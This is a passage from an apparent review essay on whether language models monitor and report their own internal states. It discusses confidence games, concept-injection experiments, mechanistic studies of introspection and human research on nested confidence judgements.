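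Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. He shows the model a question from the first test and tells it, truthfully or not, that its earlier answer was wrong. The model must then give a different answer without seeing the earlier one. Because models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, he also ran a neutral version, telling them that the earlier answer had been lost. If a model changes 30 per cent of its answers in the neutral version and 65 per cent in the game, it has achieved half of the possible increase, (65 − 30) / (100 − 30).

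No model did much better than that. Picking one of the four options at random would change the answer three-quarters of the time, and all the models changed theirs much less often. On questions they had originally got wrong, though, nearly all did better than chance, and when they changed an answer, most tended to choose the option to which they had originally given the second-highest probability. Ackerman could rule out every alternative strategy he considered, on both multiple-choice sets, only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. Even their success does not require a thought about the earlier answer, because an instruction that lowered the probability of the leading option would have much the same effect.

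These models date from 2024 and the first eight months of 2025, and developers have since replaced them. Cacioli's four models are no newer, and the newest in the benchmark by Li and colleagues are GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In Ackerman's games, newer models generally did better, so his figures may be too low for current ones. But a more capable model is not necessarily better at using its confidence. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both did worse in the Delegate Game than their general ability would suggest, and models also seemed to do worse when they reasoned before answering.

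### Reporting and shifting activations

Li Ji-An, Hua-Dong Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can control their own internal activity, using a method adapted from neurofeedback, in which people try to regulate their own brain activity. In an example from Liu and colleagues, someone looks at frightening pictures, sees a fear score calculated from her brain activity, and tries to lower it.

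The researchers calculate a score from a language model's activations by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results. Each set of weights defines a direction in the space of possible activations. The researchers show the model examples in a dialogue, labelled according to their scores. In one task the model must report the score of a new example, and in another it must shift its activations towards a given score.

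Models of various sizes, up to 70 billion weights, often reported their own activations at above-chance rates, and in some settings they could also shift them. Their success depended on the number of examples, on whether people could interpret the direction in activation space, and on how much of the variation in activations that direction accounted for. The directions that models could report or shift covered a space with far fewer dimensions than the full activation space.

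### The gap between information and action

Ackerman's models often had better information about their chances of success than they used in their choices. Liu and colleagues describe the same gap in other research. In one line of work, models' activations contained information about how difficult a problem was, but the models often failed to adapt to it. In another, models' internal signals helped improve decisions about when to call an outside tool, but researchers had to train a probe to extract and use them. Models are also poor at dividing limited effort between problems and at judging when to give up on one.

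Yax and colleagues report a finding by Kumaran (2026) that models' stated confidence tends to match whether they commit to an answer or opt out. This correlation does not show that the confidence causes the choice, because an unfamiliar question could lower the stated confidence and separately make the model opt out. To show that an internal signal causes the decision, researchers would have to alter the signal while leaving the question unchanged, and see whether the decision changed.

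Liu and colleagues conclude in their survey that language models are "not yet capable of robust metacognition". They base this partly on the models' overconfidence, their poor judgements of what they know and how they will perform, and their fragile ability to introspect and revise answers. Two experiments they describe are particularly relevant to planning. Cash and colleagues found that models, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence after seeing how they had performed. Marjanović and colleagues found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 could not detect how long its own reasoning traces were, although smaller models trained on its output do track roughly how far through their reasoning they are.

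But the survey also points out that models can improve at metacognitive tasks, and that reasoning models often check and revise their work. Liu and colleagues have themselves trained models with a reward for accurate self-assessment, which made the confidence they expressed match their internal uncertainty better. Even a prompt telling a model that it is good at metacognition had a moderate effect. A sentence is unlikely to create a new capacity, so the prompt probably changed how the model expressed uncertainty it already had. The survey also finds that models resemble people in that they monitor some subjects better than others, and that this ability is partly independent of how well they perform. These similarities are not evidence that the models' metacognitive abilities are strong.

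The verdict therefore seems right for the models tested, but some of the detailed evidence needs updating. Several of the survey's statements about differences between models and the effects of training and temperature rely on the M-ratios that Cacioli withdrew.

### Proust's and Carruthers's standards

Proust's procedural metacognition requires monitoring and control but no concept of a thought, so a language model could have it without understanding that it has a mind. In *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026) draw on her work for a similar definition, which counts monitoring as metacognitive only if the system can use what it tracks to evaluate or control what it does next. By that standard, token probabilities and probes are not enough, because researchers can read them even if the model doesn't use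 them. The Delegate Game is better evidence because the model itself has to choose.

Output consistency also resembles one property that Proust considers distinctive of metacognition. According to Proust, a person finds out whether she can remember a name by starting to remember it. A network that predicts its consistency halfway through the calculation may similarly be using a partly formed answer. A second property is that the judgement must be caused by the process it is about, which is harder to establish without altering that process. On present evidence, some models from 2024 and 2025 probably had a weak and unreliable form of procedural metacognition.

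For Carruthers, thinking about one's own thoughts requires applying concepts such as knowledge to one's own mind, and none of these experiments provides evidence that models do this. A model that delegates a question may be responding only to the question's difficulty, as Perner says of the monkeys. Ackerman controlled for features that make a question look hard in general, but a question can also be hard for one particular model.

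Unlike monkeys, language models can produce sentences such as "I don't know", and they have learned from text how people use the word "know". For Carruthers, saying "I don't know" would count as metacognition only if the model applied the concept of knowledge to itself rather than merely repeating a common phrase. The model's evidence would not have to come from inside it, because he thinks people understand themselves with the same faculty they use to understand others. What Yax and colleagues call third-person metacognition could therefore count just as well as the first-person kind.

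A variant of the Delegate Game could test this. Researchers would show a model a false record in which it had failed most questions about drug doses, then ask it to plan a patient's treatment. If it only delegated further questions about doses, it might just have learned to avoid a topic. If it also went back to a treatment plan it had already written and marked as doubtful the steps that depended on its own dose calculations, it would be reasoning from a judgement about its own reliability.

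## Whether language models represent their own internal states

Ackerman avoided asking models about themselves because models learn from text in which people describe their own minds. A model that says it feels unsure, or that a certain idea keeps coming back, may only be repeating such descriptions.

A model's true statements about itself can be just as uninformative. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. The description is correct, but the model gives it because developers trained it to, not because it has examined its own structure. As with a model's confidence, the test is to alter the internal state while leaving the text unchanged, and see whether the model's report changes.

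### Models that predict or describe their own choices

In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own answers to hypothetical questions, and a second model to predict the first one's answers. The first model's predictions were better, apparently because it had access to something the second lacked. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that the first model could have worked out the answer it would give and then read off whatever the researchers had asked about, such as the answer's first letter. A person can likewise find out how she would finish a proverb by finishing it, without thinking about her own mind.

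Siyuan Song and colleagues raised another objection in 2025, which is that models are better at predicting models that resemble them, and every model resembles itself most. According to Lindsey, they found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this resemblance would explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, describe the same work as showing that some smaller models fail to introspect about their knowledge of language.

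Dillon Plunkett and colleagues obtained a stronger positive result in 2025, which Singh and colleagues describe. They trained GPT-4o to choose between flats, refrigerators and holidays on behalf of 100 invented people. Each person had random weights for five features of the options, and the training examples showed the choices but never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model how much each feature mattered. Its answers correlated with the weights implied by its choices (*r* = 0.54), and training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation to 0.74.

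The weights were random, so the model could not have inferred them from general knowledge. But it may have stored facts about its preferences during training, just as a person may know that she reads slowly without monitoring her reading. Such knowledge is about lasting traits, so it doesn't show that the model can detect what is happening inside it at the moment.

### Concept injection

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, tested reports about current states with a technique called concept injection. To inject the concept of bread, he would:

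1. Record the model's activations at one layer just before it responds to the request "Tell me about bread".
2. Subtract the average activations for the same request about other words. The result is a vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents the concept of bread.
3. Start a new conversation, explain that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's network, and ask whether it detects one and what it is about.
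4. Add a multiple of the vector to the activations at the same layer while the model processes the question and writes its answer.

If *h* is the original list of activations and *v* is the vector, the altered list is *h* + α*v*, where α is the strength of the injection. If one activation is 0.5 higher for bread than for other words, an injection of strength 2 adds 1 to that activation. The conversation does not mention bread, so a model that relied on the text alone could name bread only by luck.

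Lindsey tried 50 words on each model. He counted a trial as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to notice an injected thought, and named the concept only after making that claim. At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20 per cent of trials. Anthropic's publicly released models produced no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3 per cent.

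In one failure, a model denied detecting anything after an injection of "ocean" and added that the ocean remained calm. The injection had clearly affected the answer, but the model did not report it. Strong injections dominated the answer completely. After a strong injection of "dust", for instance, the model claimed there was a faint speck of dust.

An injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. To check this, Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often. An injection might also make a model more likely to talk about the injected concept, and claiming to detect a thought would give it an opportunity to do so. He tested this by inviting the model to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

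In another experiment, Lindsey tested whether the model uses such information. He showed it a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but wrote the answer himself, for example "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say this, it usually called the answer an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before the answer, the model was more likely to say the answer was intended, and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread after the answer, did not have this effect. The model was therefore comparing the answer with its earlier activations. This is a form of monitoring, but a mechanism that only checks whether two patterns match could do the same.

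### Four criteria for introspective awareness

Lindsey sets four conditions that a model's description of its internal state must meet:

- **Accuracy:** the description is true.
- **Grounding:** the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- **Internality:** this influence does not pass through the model's own output. A model that has written three paragraphs about bread could infer from them that it is preoccupied with bread.
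- **Metacognitive representation:** the description comes from an internal representation of the state, and does not just translate the state into words.

The last condition excludes some accurate answers that only appear to show success. Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to say "love", and then ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and then add "love" because that is the most probable next word. The answer is accurate and depends on the internal state, but the model gave it without first registering that it had a thought about love.

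In this case the model lacks something close to metarepresentation. To meet the criterion, it would have to represent a thought about love and not only love. The criterion is a little weaker than strict metarepresentation, because a model could register that its state is unusual without registering that the state stands for something or may be wrong.

Lindsey has direct evidence of grounding, since he changed the model's states and its reports changed with them. He says his evidence of metacognitive representation is only indirect. He argues that a tendency to say "bread" would not by itself make the model answer "yes" when asked about injected thoughts, so something in the model must first detect that its activity is out of place. But he also suggests that this could be a fairly simple mechanism that reacts when activations differ from what is normal in their context.

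### Asking after the injection has ended

Lindsey continued the injection while the model answered, so the injection could have affected the answer directly. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), working mainly with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, instead injected a concept only while the model processed a fixed opening exchange. They then stopped the injection, asked the model whether there had been one, and measured the probability that its next word would be "yes". The words of the opening exchange were the same with and without an injection, so the only trace of the injection was in the numbers that the network stores for earlier tokens and uses when it processes later ones.

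At first, an injection barely changed the probability of "yes", which was 0.2 per cent without one and 0.3 per cent with one. The researchers then added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier activations and summarised Lindsey's results. The probability was then 0.8 per cent without an injection and 39.9 per cent with one. When they converted the activations of intermediate layers into word probabilities, they found an even stronger signal, which the last few layers weakened. A model may therefore carry information about an injection that does not appear in its answers.

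The intermediate layers also held information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. Under the most favourable prompt, this information removed 52 per cent of the uncertainty about the concept. The model identified "programming" 99.9 per cent of the time and "death" 89 per cent, but never "cats" or "bread".

Other results make the effect look less like self-knowledge. The model was most accurate, at 84 per cent, when the researchers asked vaguely whether some concept seemed especially salient and replaced the explanatory document with meaningless filler. It did about as well when they falsely said they had retrained its weights as when they told it the truth. In Llama-3.3-70B, the explanatory document lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is worse than guessing.

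The results on the control questions also suggest that some of the effect may come from a push towards "yes" when the model is unsure. Injections hardly changed the answers to plain factual questions, but they had more effect on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, where the probability of "yes" shifted by up to 25.8 percentage points. In several conditions, the answers to these questions shifted more than the answer to the question about the injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim to have found second-order monitoring.

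### The parts of the network that produce a report

Two research teams have traced how an injection leads to a report. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, worked mostly with the open-weight model Gemma 3 27B and 500 concepts. They found a two-stage process. In the layers soon after the injection, features they call evidence carriers respond to unusual activity. The evidence carriers then suppress "gate" features in later layers, which otherwise make the model answer "no". Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, which suppress the same gates. The model uses largely separate components in later layers to name the concept.

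One experiment counts against the idea that some concept vectors just resemble a general signal for "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts, A and B, that the model detected easily. They injected the difference A − B, and then its opposite, B − A. If detection depended on a single direction in the space of activations, at most one of these could trigger it. Both triggered detection in 23.3 per cent of the pairs.

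Gemma acquired this ability after its initial training on text. With only that training, it reported detecting a thought in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not researchers had injected one. In OLMo, another open-weight model, the ability first appeared when developers trained the model on pairs of responses to favour the better one.

Such training may also hide part of the ability, since it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the activity that leads Gemma to refuse requests, its detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, and its false alarm rate rose from zero to 7.3 per cent. If half of all trials include an injection, a "yes" from the altered model is right about 90 per cent of the time. A "no" is wrong about 28 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for the original model, so the original model's denials are almost no evidence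 that nothing was injected.

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, published in September, asked a more precise question. They gave models a text with ten labelled positions and either injected a concept at one of them or made no change. The model had to name the altered position or answer "none". The researchers scored only the first token of its answer, so it could not use anything it had already written. Someone guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 per cent of the time. The results below are averages over six ways of labelling the positions:

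| Model | Named the altered position | Answered "none" when nothing was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 88% |

These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept only the 300 concepts that each model had located best in preliminary tests. Results also varied widely around the averages. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13 per cent of the time. Still, accuracy fell below chance when the researchers injected random vectors of the same size, so the models were not just responding to the size of the change. However, a meaningful vector may disturb the network more than a random one of equal size.

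Zou and colleagues then looked for the attention heads responsible. An attention head is a component that selects earlier tokens and passes on information from them. In each model, 32 "gate heads" influenced whether the model named any position. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from a run without an injection, the model answered "none" more often. One or two "router heads" in a later layer influenced which position it named. When the researchers made these heads attend to a different position, the model named that position most often, though the effect was weaker in Gemma.

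The two groups of heads depend on each other. When the gate heads had outputs from an injection at one position and the router heads had outputs from an injection at another, the model usually named the second position. When the gate heads were restored to their normal outputs, the model named positions less often, even when the router heads supplied one.

This is good evidence that the reports depend on events inside the network, but weaker evidence of metarepresentation. A burglar alarm may have one circuit that controls the bell and another that shows which room to check, but neither circuit represents the alarm's own states as representations.

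### Apples, cows and other doubts

Hahami and colleagues (2025) concluded that part of the effect in yes-or-no tests comes from a general shift towards affirmative answers. Zou and colleagues report that this objection does not apply to harder versions with ten sentences. They designed their task this way because a shift towards "yes" could not help a model choose position 6 over position 7.

Lederman and Mahowald think that models do detect injections but get almost no information about what was injected. They tested two very large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injected thought in 53.9 per cent of trials and Llama in 31.7 per cent. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14 per cent of trials at any layer. "Apple" was the most common wrong answer for both models, making up 74.8 per cent of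 Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3 per cent of Llama's.

If a model had partial access to an injected concept, its mistakes should be related to that concept, such as answering "cake" when the concept is "bread". Instead, the mistakes tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the model first detects that something is unusual and then guesses what it is. It sometimes guesses correctly because the injection makes it more likely to talk about the concept.

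They tested this by replacing the model's initial "Ok" with the name of the concept, for example "Bread". This made Qwen and Llama much better at naming the concept, but improved detection less. In another experiment, they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, and Qwen named the concept far less often. The results with nine concepts in *Latent Introspection* seem to suggest that models represent more about their internal states than this. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the method doesn't clearly separate recognising a concept from merely being more likely to mention it.

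Lederman and Mahowald's controls also show that an injection can easily produce false claims. In one setting, Qwen claimed 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. But at some layers it reported injections into itself more often than it gave any of these false answers, so they still conclude that it introspects.

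Adam Morris and Dillon Plunkett pointed out in 2025 that an injection might cause a report directly, rather than by causing the state that the report describes. Suppose a drug makes a man sad and, through a separate effect on his speech, also makes him say that he is sad. His statement is true, but he would have made it even if the drug had not made him sad. Similarly, if researchers change a model's activations and its report changes, that does not prove that the report depends on the "thought" they meant to create.

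### Whether detecting an anomaly is introspection

For Singh and colleagues, introspection requires both privileged access, meaning that the model could not produce the report from the input alone, and a second-order computation, in which some state represents a first-order state. They show that the neurofeedback experiments of Li Ji-An and colleagues do not establish privileged access. A simple classifier given only the input predicted the scores as well as the models did. For a direction in activation space unrelated to the meaning of the sentences, the models did little better than if they had always given the more common label. The models may therefore have been classifying sentences rather than reporting their own activations.

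Concept injection tests privileged access, because the input stays the same. But Singh and colleagues object that "somebody altered my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They separated the two with a "gaslight" prompt, which told the model that it was obsessed with some concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. This made the situation unusual without any injection.

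Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B both reproduced Lindsey's pattern in the usual test, with some detections and very few false alarms. But they often reported an injected thought in the gaslight condition too. When Singh and colleagues let them choose among an injection, a manipulation of the text and no intervention, neither could reliably tell the first two apart. Llama tended to choose the injection, and Qwen tended to choose no intervention. Gemma 3 27B also failed this test. The researchers could not test the Claude model that Lindsey had used.

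This result shows that the models cannot identify where an unusual state came from, but they may still be able to monitor the state itself. If someone tells a woman to think about elephants and then asks whether an outside influence has put a thought into her head, she could reasonably say yes. Singh and colleagues accept that a system that genuinely monitors its own states might be unable to identify where those states came from. They also say that a model could pass their test without metarepresentation, for example by learning to recognise the typical signature of an injection.

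Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly counts as introspection if the anomaly began inside the model and the model's report meets Lindsey's criteria. Lederman and Mahowald make a similar point by comparing the models with people. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers could tell which stockings they preferred but invented the reasons. A real signal followed by an invented explanation may be normal in human introspection too.

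The disagreement is partly about what counts as introspection, much as the dispute over monkeys that respond to a weak memory trace is partly about what counts as metacognition. Singh and colleagues say they are criticising only the claim that models have a special capacity to inspect their own states. They agree that introspection in a weaker sense, such as inferring one's own states the way one infers other people's, would be easier to show. The remaining question is whether the anomaly signal represents the model's own state or merely responds to it.

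### Representations that a model can put into words

A study that Anthropic published in July 2026 looked for the internal states on which reports depend. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, examined several Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They wanted to find out what a model is ready to say at any moment, even if it never says it. For each layer, they calculated

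*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer)

Each entry in *J* is the average effect of a small change in one activation at this layer on one activation at the final layer, for the same token or a later one. The researchers averaged over a thousand texts so that the result would not depend on a single context. Combining *J* with the network's usual last step, which turns activations into word probabilities, gives a ranked list of words that the current activations make the model more likely to say. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the part of the model's activity that these words can describe.

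In one experiment, the researchers asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before it answered, "soccer" was prominent in the J-space. When they replaced the soccer component with an equal amount of the rugby component, the model named rugby. They then split each concept vector into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and the rest. Swapping the J-space parts put the new item among the model's five most probable answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the rest, scaled to the same size. That smaller effect disappeared when they stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

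The last step helps address Morris and Plunkett's worry. If the injection had affected the reports by some other route, holding the J-space fixed should not have removed the effect, so it is reasonable to conclude that these reports depend on a particular set of internal states. However, the evidence concerns which concept a model names, not whether it can detect that a concept is out of place. In the version with injected thoughts, the researchers wrote the start of the model's answer, which claimed that it had detected something.

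Another experiment comes closer to metarepresentation. The researchers told the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a crooked painting. During the copying, the J-space contained "orange" and sometimes "lemon", but also "thinking", "imagine" and "imagery". Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model represented both the fruit and the act of imagining it. When they told a model not to think about something and it failed, "damn" appeared in the J-space.

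In a person, we would take this as a sign that she had caught herself. In the model, "imagine" may only reflect the instruction to perform a mental activity, and "damn" may be a word that often follows failure in human writing. Researchers could use the study's methods to check this by removing "imagine", "thinking" and related words from the J-space while leaving "orange" in place. If the model could still name the fruit but could no longer tell whether it had imagined the fruit or read about it, those words would be marking the orange as something imagined. If nothing changed, the words would probably be left over from the instruction.

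### What would count as representing a state as a state

Strong coffee can make a woman talk too quickly. It can also make her thoughts race, and she may notice this and leave an important letter until the morning. The coffee affects her in both cases, but she represents her own state and uses what she knows about it only in the second.

A language model's internal state always affects its output, so an accurate report of that state doesn't by itself show that the model represents it. Singh and colleagues imagine a network in which injections make activations larger, and large activations directly trigger the sentence "my activations were altered". The report would be reliable, but nothing in the network has to represent the activations as activations. They suggest three kinds of evidence that would make metarepresentation more likely.

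One is that the signal generalises as its supposed meaning requires. If it means "my processing is abnormal", it should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The evidence so far is mixed. Lindsey found that random vectors triggered detection in only 9 of 100 trials, even at high strength, and the models that Zou and colleagues tested could not locate them. But the gaslight prompts did trigger reports. Singh and colleagues cite this as evidence against the claim that models detect injections specifically, but we would expect it if the signal meant only that the model's state was unusual.

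Another is that the rest of the network uses the signal as information about its own processing, for example to express more doubt or correct a mistake. Lindsey's experiment with the unintended word comes closest to showing this, since the model used its earlier activations to decide whether to disown an answer, though only after he asked.

The third is that researchers can separate the content of the signal from what triggers it. In the imaginary network, they could enlarge the activations without an injection, or make an injection that left their size unchanged. If the report appeared in the first case but not the second, the signal would be about size at most.

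A single experiment could combine these tests. A model would add up the totals on three invoices, and researchers would inject a misleading number while it read the second, without telling it about injections. If the model represented its own reading as possibly wrong, it should reread the second invoice and trust the other two. In a control condition, the second invoice itself would contain a garbled figure, and the model should doubt the invoice and ask for a better copy, since rereading would not help. Researchers could then disable components such as Zou and colleagues' gate heads. If the model still added correctly but no longer reread the second invoice after an injection, they would have found a process that monitors the model's reading and is separate from the reading itself.

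## Thoughts about thoughts about thoughts, in people and language models

The experiments with injected concepts test whether a model can represent one of its own states. People can go a step further, as when a woman who doubts her estimate of a journey's length wonders whether her doubt is justified. Many authors call this recursive thought, but the word "recursive" also covers at least three other things, some of which language models do constantly.

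### Four things called recursive

- **Repeating a process on its own output.** To find the square root of 2, we can start with a guess *x* and replace it with the average of *x* and 2/*x*. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each result goes back into the calculation, but nothing in it represents an earlier guess as a guess.
- **Stacking one monitor above another.** A smoke alarm monitors the air, a circuit monitors the alarm's battery, and a computer at a security firm may check that the circuit still responds. Each monitor needs only a signal from the one below it.
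- **Nesting a thought inside a thought.** The woman with two job offers thinks that her doubt about the commute is just tiredness. She is thinking about her doubt, and her doubt is about the commute.
- **Using one's own description.** Take the instruction *Write the following, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write the following, then write it again in quotation marks:"*. Anyone who follows it produces a copy of the whole instruction. Programs can print their own code in much the same way.

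The claim that planning and deliberation require thoughts about thoughts is about nesting, where one thought is about another. A route search repeats a procedure on its own results, and a thermostat with a fault detector has two monitors, but neither needs to represent a thought as something that may be wrong. The self-copying instruction contains a complete description of itself but has no thoughts.

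### Whether two levels are enough

The arguments for the claim require only two levels of thought. The conclusion the woman reached at midnight is about the jobs, and her distrust is about that conclusion. She could go on to ask whether her distrust is reasonable, and there would always be another level, as in Lipman's regress of decisions about how to decide, but she can stop at any level.

Some decisions do seem to involve a third level. Redshaw argues that complex decisions often depend on anticipated counterfactual thinking. The woman might imagine herself in five years, looking back on this weekend and wishing she had chosen a different future. This takes three steps of mental time travel, first to the later self, then back to the present choice, and then forward again to the life she would have missed. Redshaw allows that the nesting may lie in how we describe such thoughts and not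 in how the mind produces them. Either way, she needs this structure to anticipate *regret*, whereas she can anticipate loneliness just by imagining being lonely in five years.

A third level can still make deliberation better. Suppose the woman has inspected a flat and judged it free of damp. Signing the lease today will gain her £1,000 if she is right and cost her £1,500 if she is wrong. If she is 70 per cent confident, signing is worth 0.7 × 1,000 − 0.3 × 1,500 = £250 on average. Now suppose she is unsure how good she is at spotting damp, and thinks it equally likely that she is right 90 per cent of the time or only 50 per cent of the time. The average is still 70 per cent, so signing is still worth £250.

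The difference appears if she can ask a friend who knows how good her eye is. If it is good, she will sign, which is worth £750, and if it is poor, she will walk away. On average she can expect £375, which is £125 more than she could expect without asking. If she had been certain that 70 per cent was right, asking would have gained her nothing. Uncertainty about her own confidence therefore matters when she can reduce it. That makes a third level useful for deliberating well, but someone who never reached it could still deliberate.

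### How many levels people can follow

Most research on how many levels of nested thoughts people can follow is about other people's minds. In a 1998 study by Peter Kinderman, Robin Dunbar and Richard Bentall, students listened to short stories and answered questions about what one character thought another believed or wanted. They did well up to about four levels but made many more mistakes beyond that. They had much less trouble with equally long chains of ordinary events, so poor memory for the stories does not explain the increase in mistakes.

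Cathleen O'Grady and colleagues found a higher limit in 2015. Their participants followed at least seven levels, both when a narrator described the characters' thoughts and when actors performed the scenes. The acted scenes may have been easier, which suggests some of the difficulty in such tests comes from the language of the questions.

Redshaw compares two kinds of sentence to show how much a sentence's form affects how hard it is to understand. "This is the landlord who hired the agent who lost the key that opens the cellar" is easy, and we could add clauses to the end indefinitely. "The key that the agent that the landlord hired lost opens the cellar" describes the same events but is much harder, because the reader has to remember each unfinished clause while another begins inside it. Redshaw thinks mental time travel has a similar limit on depth, since each imagined self must contain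 another.

### Confidence about one's own confidence

Psychologists test how far people can judge their own judgements by asking them how sure they are of their confidence. In *Confidence at the limits of human nested cognition* (2022), Recht, Jovanovic and colleagues gave participants a simple visual task. Participants decided what they saw, rated their confidence in each decision, compared two successive confidence ratings, and then rated how certain they were of that comparison. This last rating, a fourth-order judgement, was still better than chance. Recht and colleagues could explain this with a computational model in which people have detailed evidence about what they saw, and that evidence degrades with each further level of judgement.

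People can do better than chance at this without examining their confidence, however. Sherman and Seth (2024), in *Knowing that you know that you know?*, asked 30 people which of two clouds contained more dots. They presented each trial as an exam, and participants predicted their grade from A to D. After every two exams, participants chose the one on which they thought their prediction was more accurate. The researchers scored a prediction as

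1 − (confidence − accuracy)²

where confidence runs from 0 for a D to 1 for an A, and accuracy is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose someone is right 90 per cent of the time when she predicts an A and 60 per cent when she predicts a C. Her A predictions will score 0.90 on average and her C predictions 0.69. She can therefore do well by always choosing the exam with the higher grade, without asking how good either prediction was.

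Participants tended to choose exams they were more confident about. Their confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better on the chosen exams by one measure: the probability that a right answer has a higher predicted grade than a wrong one, counting ties as half, was 0.04 higher. The M-ratio, which adjusts for how well people do the task itself, was no higher. When Sherman and Seth compared only exams with the same predicted grade, the 0.04 advantage fell to 0.03 and was no longer statistically significant. It also disappeared when they left out the extreme grades. They concluded that participants relied partly on the shortcut of trusting their most extreme ratings. But the fall from 0.04 to 0.03 is very small, so the comparison of equal grades does not show that participants used only this shortcut.

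Zheng, Recht and Rahnev (2023), in *Common computations for metacognition and meta-metacognition*, obtained a clearer effect with 36 people, who judged which of two squares contained more dots. In one condition, participants rated their confidence as low or high, then rated their certainty about that rating on the same scale. Their M-ratio averaged 0.96 when they were certain of the rating and 0.46 when they were uncertain. So they seemed to know when their confidence was a good guide to whether they were right.

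In the other condition, the same people gave a single confidence rating from 1 to 4. The researchers treated 1 and 4 as ratings a person was certain of, and 2 and 3 as ratings she was uncertain of. The M-ratios were almost identical to those in the first condition, at 0.98 and 0.45. To see why, suppose someone is right on 55, 65, 80 and 95 per cent of the trials she rates 1, 2, 3 and 4. Her accuracy differs by 15 percentage points between ratings 2 and 3, but by 40 between ratings 1 and 4. Her confidence is therefore a better guide to her accuracy when it is extreme, even though she has only a single sense of how sure she is.

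Zheng and colleagues conclude that one system probably produces both kinds of judgement, at least in perception. Their wording of the question makes the agreement between the two conditions less surprising. They asked participants who had reported high confidence whether they were absolutely sure of the answer or just had a strong feeling that it was right. Participants could respond by describing their confidence in the answer more precisely, without thinking about their confidence rating. Those who did this condition first gave similar results, so participants were probably not copying the 1-to-4 scale, but the question itself may have led them to make up a scale.

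The evidence for a separate judgement is better outside perception. Zheng and colleagues cite a study by Marion Händel and Eva Fritzsche (2016), in which weak students overestimated their performance but also knew that they were poor at estimating it. A student can learn from past exam results that she estimates poorly, which she could not learn from her feeling of confidence alone.

*Think twice* (Elosegi, Rahnev and Soto, 2023) reports an experiment in which people's confidence in their answers became more accurate when they reassessed it. They were judging their answers again, which does not require making a judgement about their confidence.

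### A training method that uses such judgements

In their survey, Liu and colleagues write that whether language models can assess their own confidence judgements "has yet to be studied". Later studies do not seem to have tested this. The benchmark by Li and colleagues has a task for what psychologists call second-order metacognition, but the model rates only its confidence in an answer. The models that Yax and colleagues trained also judged only their chances of answering correctly.

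The closest thing is a training method from June 2026. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, wanted the confidence that a model states to match its internal confidence, whether or not its answers are true. They estimate internal confidence by sampling several responses to the same question and checking how consistently the model makes a given claim. Training then proceeds as follows:

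1. The model writes an answer and gives each sentence a confidence score. Suppose it writes four sentences and scores them 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.9.
2. The researchers compare these scores with the model's consistency. If that is 0.85, 0.4, 0.55 and 0.95, and a match means a difference of less than 0.1, three of the four scores match. The true level of faithfulness, *F*, is 0.75.
3. The model predicts its own faithfulness. Suppose it says 0.55.
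4. The quality of this prediction is *Z* = 1 − (0.55 − 0.75)² = 0.96.
5. If the answer is more faithful than the average of the model's other attempts, the researchers multiply the credit it earns for faithfulness by 1 + *Z*, here 1.96. An answer that is less faithful than average gets no such bonus.

The model therefore learns most from answers in which its confidence was faithful and it correctly predicted this. The researchers report improvements of up to 63 per cent over ordinary reinforcement learning. They trained on a single dataset, but the benefit carried over to other tasks without reducing accuracy. The models also became better at predicting their own faithfulness.

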